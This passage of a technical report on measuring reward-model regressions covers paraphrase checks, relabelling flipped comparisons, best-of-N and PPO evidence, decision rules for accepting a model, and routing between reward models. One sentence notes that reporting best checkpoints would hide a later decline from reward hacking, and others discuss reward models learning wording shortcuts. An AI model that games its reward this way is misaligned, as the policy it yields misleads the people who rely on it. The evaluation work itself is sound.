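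An evaluator can test for reliance on wording by having a language model paraphrase both answers. Razin and colleagues trained reward models to prefer agreement over disagreement, using only four hand-written answers of each kind. Implicit reward models, which score an answer by its probability, got every original comparison right but only about 2% of the paraphrased ones. Explicit reward models, the usual kind, got every comparison right in both sets. On UltraFeedback, however, paraphrasing and translation reduced the explicit models' accuracy too. The useful comparison is therefore between the source gains before and after paraphrasing.

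### Relabelling the flips without the old labels

To look for label errors, annotators judge a sample of the flipped comparisons again, following the source dataset's guidelines. They shouldn't see the original labels or know which model preferred which answer. The sample should be mixed with some comparisons on which the models agree, and the answers in each comparison should appear in random order.

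The sample needs positive flips (newly right) as well as negative ones (newly wrong), because a wrong label can disguise a loss as a gain as well as the reverse. Write e₋ for the share of negative flips with wrong labels and e₊ for the share of positive ones. Then

corrected change = positive flips × (1 − 2e₊) − negative flips × (1 − 2e₋).

The earlier example assumed 78 negative and 59 positive flips for the confidence-based student, a net loss of 19 comparisons. If 10% of the labels in each group were wrong, correcting them would shrink the loss to about 15. If 20% of the labels were wrong for the negative flips and 10% for the positive ones, correcting them would eliminate the loss. In that second case, an evaluator who relabelled only the negative flips would mistakenly report a gain of about 12.

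Each corrected label changes the net result by two comparisons, so 10 corrections in the student's favour would erase its loss. SEAM would need 72, or almost 8% of the whole test set, plus one more for each correction against it. That many corrections seems unlikely for a dataset whose creators had already removed the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, but nobody has published such a check.

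Clymer and colleagues carried out a small audit of this kind on their own data. An undergraduate judged 21 to 25 examples from each of seven datasets. The student agreed with at least 95% of the labels in six datasets but only 61% (14 of 23) in the seventh, which asked which of two Reddit comments had received more votes. With so few examples, the true rate for the seventh could be anywhere from about 41% to 78%. Three of the 21 programming examples were also marked as faulty, including one whose comments pointed out all the bugs. Annotators who relabel flips should likewise be able to reject a comparison rather than have to choose a winner.

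If conflicting rules are a possible cause, a second group of annotators can judge the same comparisons by the target dataset's guidelines. The new model may have learned a different standard if the first group mostly agrees with the original labels and the second mostly agrees with the new model. SEAM's student is a plausible case, because its training labels came from reasoning about general principles instead of from HelpSteer3's guidelines. For this student, the second group would judge by those principles. Even if a different standard explains the lower score, the new model is still worse for the job if the assistant has to satisfy the people who wrote the source guidelines.

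### Comparing with the strong ceiling

The strong ceiling learned from the original labels. If it gets a student's negative flips right, those labels were good enough for a model of that size to learn from, and the problem is probably the weak labels or the training method. If the ceiling is often wrong on them too, the test labels may be faulty or the comparisons may be difficult. This test can't separate good judgement from a shortcut, because the ceiling may have learned the same shortcut from the same labels.

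Even without saved outputs, the published accuracies give some evidence about SEAM. If the student had replaced shortcuts with better general judgement, it should score well relative to the ceiling on both targets. SEAM scored 1.93 points above the ceiling on Anthropic Helpful but 3.36 below it on UltraFeedback. This doesn't look like a general improvement, but it would fit a change of standard that happened to suit one target.

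### Choosing the best of four answers

Even a real loss of accuracy matters only if it leads to worse results in use. One use is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Testing a reward model this way takes relatively little compute because it requires no further training.

Le and colleagues tested how well Llama students trained on each of the helpfulness datasets chose among four UltraFeedback answers. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts for which the student picked the best answer, so guessing would give about 25%.

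| Training source | Student | Top-1 accuracy | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Naive | 45.17 | 69.58 |
| HelpSteer3 | Confidence-based | 47.09 | 70.53 |
| HelpSteer3 | ANCHOR | 48.86 | 72.14 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Naive | 44.18 | 70.31 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Confidence-based | 44.21 | 70.51 |
| Anthropic Helpful | ANCHOR | 45.24 | 70.68 |
| UltraFeedback | Naive | 53.55 | 76.37 |
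| UltraFeedback | Confidence-based | 52.84 | 75.45 |
| UltraFeedback | ANCHOR | 55.47 | 77.44 |

(The pairwise accuracies differ slightly from those in the main results, by a full point for the confidence-based student trained on HelpSteer3. The preprint doesn't explain why.)

For each training source, the student with the higher pairwise accuracy also picked the best answer more often (top-1 accuracy). The correlation between the two measures is 0.97 over all nine students, but much of it comes from the three UltraFeedback students, which did better on both. The correlation is 0.76 for the other six. The two confidence-based students trained on HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful have almost the same pairwise accuracy, but their top-1 accuracies differ by nearly 3 points.

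These results support the idea that target gains are useful on the target, but they don't test the regression cost. The experiment left out SEAM, the student with the large source losses, and didn't test selection on HelpSteer3 prompts. The confidence-based student lost 2.12 points on HelpSteer3 and still chose better UltraFeedback answers than the naive student, but any harm from that loss would be expected to appear on HelpSteer3 prompts. The experiment therefore can't show how much a point of regression cost matters in use, or whether NTS should weight it the same as a point of target gain.

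### Larger tests of selection and policy training

Malik and colleagues compared many more reward models, 113 in all, on a benchmark that gives four answers to each prompt. In all but one category, only one answer is correct. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results in best-of-16 selection on seven tasks, including maths, programming and factual questions. *RM-Bench* (2024) had earlier reported the same tendency for its own benchmark, using one set of programming problems and one of maths problems.

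A correlation of 0.87 among models with very different scores is weak evidence of what a loss of 1 or 2 points means in use. It also comes from comparing separate models on a general benchmark, rather than from comparing a new model with its reference on one kind of data.

Accuracy was a weaker guide when Malik and colleagues used the reward models to train a policy. They ran PPO with 17 reward models, each time from the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, about as good as the same starting policy trained directly on preferences, which averaged 60.3. However, they reported the best checkpoint for each reward model over several training settings, so any later decline from reward hacking wouldn't appear in these figures.

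However, the policy did much worse if the reward model started from a different language model than the policy, or had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely helped. A general benchmark didn't reveal this problem, which is a good reason to measure source accuracy on the kind of prompts the policy will train on. Malik and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that the spread of a reward model's scores, which pairwise accuracy ignores, affects policy training.

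*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports much weaker correlations for reward models that judge answers by an individual user's preferences. It ranks the models by benchmark accuracy and by results in use, and a correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical. Its own benchmark had a correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, while two older benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. These values are all multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six models were ranked. In that case, a correlation of at least 0.37 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the results are too uncertain to contradict those of Malik and colleagues.

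A developer can directly measure how a particular drop in source score affects selection. The policy writes 16 answers to each of several hundred source prompts, and the old and new reward models each pick one. Where the picks differ, annotators compare them without knowing which model chose which. If the old model's picks win clearly more often, the drop makes selection worse in practice. If the picks win equally often, the drop may be harmless for selection, but a developer who plans to train a policy on the rewards would still need a short training run with each model, because optimisation can expose errors that choosing among 16 answers doesn't.

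## Reporting the results and deciding whether to accept the model

The same results can justify accepting a reward model for one use and rejecting it for another. For example, the confidence-based student is 2.12 points worse than its weak supervisor on HelpSteer3 but 8.06 points better on Anthropic Helpful. Whether to accept it depends on what the developer needs it to score, and it is better to specify that need before seeing the results.

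### What to write down before testing

Technology companies face the same problem when they test changes to a product. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's approach. Success metrics, such as minutes of music played, are those a change should improve. Guardrail metrics, such as minutes of podcasts played, must not fall by more than a fixed margin. A change must significantly improve at least one success metric and pass on every guardrail. Spotify also watches for any significant deterioration and checks that the experiment ran properly.

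For a reward model, target accuracy is the success metric and source accuracy is the guardrail. Schultzberg and colleagues want the decision rule in writing because otherwise different teams apply different standards and nobody can control the risk of a wrong decision. They also considered combining everything into one metric, but found that designing a good one usually takes long research and wide agreement, and that a complicated one is hard to interpret. Using the Net Transfer Score (NTS) avoids that research because it fixes the weight of a source loss at one.

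Zhang applied a written rule to updates of the multimodal model that learns to decline unanswerable questions. An update passes if the 95% confidence interval for its change in accuracy on answerable questions lies entirely above −1 point and the interval for its change in correct refusals lies above zero. Ordinary fine-tuning raised correct refusals from 54.63% to 87.47%, but the update failed because accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.90 points, with an interval from −2.84 to −1.01. Zhang then froze the models and tested them on a new set of images, where the same fine-tuned model passed. The report therefore has to name the test set on which a model passed or failed.

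A full report on a reward model has eight items. The developer writes down the first four before testing and publishes the others afterwards, in this order:

| Item | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | how much a source loss matters |
| 2. Reference model | what the gains and losses are relative to |
| 3. Source and target test sets | whether the developer left out a domain with bad results |
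| 4. Tolerated loss and decision rule | whether the developer chose the limit to let the model pass |
| 5. Raw accuracy of every model on every domain, with test sizes | the gains against another reference, or with other weights |
| 6. Signed source and target gains, with paired intervals | whether chance could explain a loss |
| 7. Negative and positive flips in each domain | how many correct judgements the new model lost |
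| 8. Any combined score | nothing, because they can calculate it from item 5 |

The combined score comes last because readers can't work out the target gain and source loss from it alone. An NTS of 5.94 could mean a target gain of 5.94 points and no source loss, or a target gain of 20 points and a source loss of 14.06.

Raw accuracies are the most useful item for readers who disagree with the developer's choices. Le and colleagues give only derived scores in their main table, but their appendix has the accuracies. Seven of the published gains for ANCHOR don't match those accuracies, which nobody could have noticed without the appendix. Items 6 and 7 also need the saved outputs for each comparison.

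### Matching the rule to the use

A constraint rejects any model whose source loss could exceed the tolerated loss. It is the right rule when the developer still uses the model on the source domain and errors there could do serious harm. If the source domain is safety, for example, better judgement of writing style shouldn't make up for rewarding dangerous answers.

If the developer has retired the source domain, a gain on the target domain is enough to accept the model, and the report should give the retirement as the reason for ignoring source accuracy. A developer who stops offering a coding assistant but still uses old coding prompts to train the next assistant hasn't retired the coding domain.

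When the model judges both domains in known proportions and no error is especially harmful, the developer can weight the gains by traffic. If a share s of the comparisons comes from the source domain,

change in overall accuracy = s × source gain + (1 − s) × target gain.

Unlike in NTS, source gains count here. With HelpSteer3 as the source and Anthropic Helpful as the target, the changes from the weak supervisor, in points, are:

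| Student | 5% source | 20% source | 50% source | 80% source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.6 | +1.7 |
| Confidence-based | +7.6 | +6.0 | +3.0 | −0.1 |
| SEAM | +8.7 | +4.8 | −2.9 | −10.5 |
| ANCHOR | +8.0 | +7.3 | +5.9 | +4.5 |

SEAM's net change turns negative once more than 9.95 / (9.95 + 15.67) = 38.8% of the comparisons in use come from the source. The confidence-based student's turns negative above 8.06 / (8.06 + 2.12) = 79.2%. The naive student and ANCHOR improve on the supervisor at any share. SEAM is the best of the four only when the source share is below 8.4%.

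These figures assume that an error costs the same in both domains. If a source error costs k times as much as a target error,

break-even share = target gain / (target gain + k × source loss).

With k = 3, the break-even share falls to 17.5% for SEAM and 55.9% for the confidence-based student. A developer who can't estimate k even roughly should use a constraint instead.

The share s should count the comparisons the reward model makes, rather than users or prompts. If the assistant writes 16 answers to each source prompt and 4 to each target prompt, the source domain's share of comparisons is larger than its share of prompts. These shares also change over time, so it helps to publish the break-even share, which the developer can later check against actual use.

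The break-even share is uncertain. Assuming 15% flips, as before, the 95% interval for the confidence-based student's source gain runs from −4.6 to +0.4 points. If the true loss were 4.6 points, the student would stop being an improvement at a source share of 64% instead of 79.2%.

### A report for the confidence-based student

The reference model is the Llama weak supervisor. The intended use, tolerated loss and decision rule are missing, which is normal for a preprint that compares training methods. The rest of the report would look like this, with "missing" for anything that Le and colleagues don't publish:

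| | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful (target) | UltraFeedback (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test comparisons | 915 | 2,332 | 1,728 |
| Supervisor's accuracy | 74.03 | 52.96 | 63.89 |
| Student's accuracy | 71.91 | 61.02 | 71.53 |
| Gain | −2.12 | +8.06 | +7.64 |
| Paired 95% interval | missing | missing | missing |
| Negative flips | missing (at least 19) | missing | missing |
| Positive flips | missing | missing | missing |
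| Results of each training run | missing | missing | missing |
| Net Transfer Score | | 5.94 | 5.52 |

The missing intervals matter much more for the source than for the targets. If we treat the accuracies as coming from one run, they limit the number of flips and therefore the width of each interval. Even with the most flips possible, the intervals for the two target gains would start at 4.3 and 3.9 points, so both gains are clearly real. The interval for the source change could be as narrow as −3.1 to −1.2 points or as wide as −6.9 to +2.6, so the source loss could still be due to chance.

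Each rule leads to a decision about replacing the supervisor with this student. The first three target Anthropic Helpful, and the tolerated loss of 2 points is illustrative:

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint, tolerated loss of 2 points | source gain of −2.12 | reject |
| Traffic, 50% source | +2.97 overall | accept |
| Traffic, 90% source | −1.10 overall | reject |
| Target gain only, source retired | +8.06 on Anthropic Helpful | accept |
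| Supervisor kept for source prompts | no change on the source, +8.06 on the target | accept for target prompts |

The student fails the constraint whatever the missing interval is, because the measured loss is more than 2 points. If the tolerated loss were 3 points, the decision would depend on the number of flips, which is missing. The lower confidence limit would be −2.9 with the fewest possible flips, which is a pass, and −6.1 with the most, which is a fail. With 15% flips it would be −4.2, so the student would probably fail, but the developer should get the saved outputs before deciding.

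All of these decisions compare the student only with its supervisor. A developer who also had the ANCHOR student would choose it under every rule in the table, although it leads by only 0.13 points on Anthropic Helpful.

### Keeping the old model for the source domain

A developer can keep both reward models and use a router, usually a small classifier, to send source prompts to the old model and target prompts to the new one. If the router makes no mistakes, source accuracy stays the same and overall accuracy rises by (1 − s) × target gain. For SEAM at an even split, this turns a loss of 2.86 points into a gain of 4.98. ANCHOR alone gains 5.88 points at the same split, so routing doesn't remove the need for a student that does well on both domains.

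Routing mistakes reduce SEAM's gain. If the router sent 10% of each kind of prompt to the wrong model, and those prompts were typical of their domain, the gain would fall from 4.98 to 3.69 points.

The developer can limit source losses by choosing the router's threshold carefully. Zhang's method for unanswerable questions similarly uses a small classifier to decide when to replace a frozen model's answer with "none of the above". At its default threshold, the classifier replaced 298 correct answers on a test with 5,626 answerable questions. Zhang then chose a threshold that kept lost answers to at most 0.5% on separate data. This reduced the loss on the test to 8 answers, but correct refusals also fell from 92.16% to 74.05%. A developer could likewise send a prompt to the new reward model only when the router is confident enough that the prompt belongs to the target domain.

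The same model must score every answer to a given prompt, because scores from two reward models aren't on the same scale. If different models score different prompts, the developer should rescale the scores before training a policy on them. Otherwise, the prompts scored by the model with more spread-out scores will affect the policy more.

Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, tried a harder version of the task. Their router looks at a prompt and two answers and predicts which of four small reward models will pick the better answer. They trained it on HelpSteer3 and RM-Bench, then tested it on new HelpSteer3 comparisons and on RewardBench 2, which was unfamiliar to it. The table compares it with the best of the four models, which was the same one on both tests:

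| Test | Best single model | Router | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 81.43 | 90.31 | +8.88 |
| RewardBench 2, all | 87.65 | 87.92 | +0.27 |
| Factuality | 84.33 | 84.85 | +0.52 |
| Precise instructions | 68.44 | 65.60 | −2.84 |
| Maths | 81.18 | 86.83 | +5.65 |
| Safety | 96.00 | 96.20 | +0.20 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 95.73 | 92.07 | −3.66 |

(The accuracies are high partly because Wu and Lu kept only comparisons that at least one of the four models got right.)

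Nearly all of the router's advantage disappeared on unfamiliar data, and despite a small overall gain, it did worse on precise instructions and focus. Wu and Lu add a second stage that keeps adjusting the router while the policy trains. In a simulation on the RewardBench 2 comparisons, this raised accuracy only from 87.92% to 88.23%. Telling HelpSteer3 prompts from Anthropic Helpful ones should be easier than predicting which model is right, partly because the HelpSteer3 prompts are much longer on average. But the router still needs its own test on recent prompts, and a report on the combined system should give accuracy in each domain.

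### Signs of a misleading report

Readers can spot several common problems without access to the models:

- If a developer reports only a combined score, the table has an average or an NTS but no accuracies.
- If the reference model changes, accuracy minus gain gives different results in rows that should share a reference. This can also be a simple slip, as with the seven gains for ANCHOR. A gain over a model whose own accuracy doesn't appear anywhere is harder to excuse.
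- If a developer picks the targets after seeing the results, the list may differ from the original plan, from one model to the next, or from the team's earlier papers. Reporting only UltraFeedback, for example, would hide the loss on Anthropic Helpful of the Qwen student trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3.
- If a developer drops the source test set, the training dataset has no column of its own, or the average covers fewer datasets than before.

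None of these signs proves bad faith, and there can be good reasons to drop a test set. For instance, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties category of RewardBench 2 because its questions each have several correct answers, which doesn't fit a test where the judge picks one best answer. The paper discloses this and reports that 1,763 of the 1,865 cases remain.

Leaving out a category changes what the average means, even when the omission is justified. In Malik and colleagues' results, the reward model LMUnit-llama3.1-70b averages 80.5 across all six categories, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averages 78.4. Without the Ties category, the ranking reverses, with LMUnit at 78.5 and Skywork at 79.5. A five-category average is therefore not comparable with a six-category one.

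### What current papers report

Recent papers on reward models commonly give results by domain, which is much of what readers need. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) covers seven benchmarks and splits RewardBench 2 into its six categories. *Personalized RewardBench* lists raw accuracies in three domains, so readers can calculate comparisons that the paper doesn't make. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 beats the 1-billion-parameter version by at least 4 points in two domains but is 3.7 points behind in the third.

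A score on a general benchmark can't replace a test on the developer's own domains. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) reports that conventional reward models that scored well on standard benchmarks did poorly at judging long research reports.

Broad categories can also hide losses. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) divides the safety part of RM-Bench into 284 harmful prompts that a model should refuse and 157 that only sound harmful and that it should answer. A reward model that came to favour refusals might gain 5 points of accuracy on the first group and lose 9 on the second, and its pooled safety accuracy would barely change.

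Benchmarks also weight their categories differently in the overall score. *RewardBench* (2024) gives half weight to a category made from older test sets, partly because those sets are noisy. Giving that category full weight would lower one leading model's overall score from 85.7 to 84.6. Malik and colleagues weight all six categories of RewardBench 2 equally, so the 102 questions in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus.

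Signed differences are the next step after raw accuracies. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports them for 12 test subsets in an experiment that removes domain reweighting from its training method. Without reweighting, overall accuracy falls by 1.94 points and the code average falls by 3.43, while the maths average rises by 0.09. The largest drop is 9.59 points on a set of coding comparisons, but the accuracies suggest that this set has only 73 comparisons, so the drop would amount to seven answers. The differences are also between models trained with and without reweighting, so they don't show whether either model got worse than the one it started from.

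*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures change against the parent model before fine-tuning, which is the more suitable reference. It studies language models rather than reward models, and general abilities fell by 33.2 points on average after ordinary fine-tuning. Its charts show the change in each ability separately, with the fine-tuned abilities on one side and the general ones on the other. The same layout would work well for a reward model, with target domains in place of fine-tuned abilities and source domains in place of general ones.

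Malik and colleagues report results for two versions of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, so readers can already make such a comparison. The average is 75.8 for the original and 75.3 for version 0.2, which looks like almost no change. By category, version 0.2 is 3.0 points better on factuality and 2.7 better on safety, but 3.3 worse on maths and 2.8 worse on precise instructions. A developer who used the model mainly to judge maths would want to look into the drop in maths before switching. However, that category has only 183 prompts, so the drop is about six prompts and could easily be chance.
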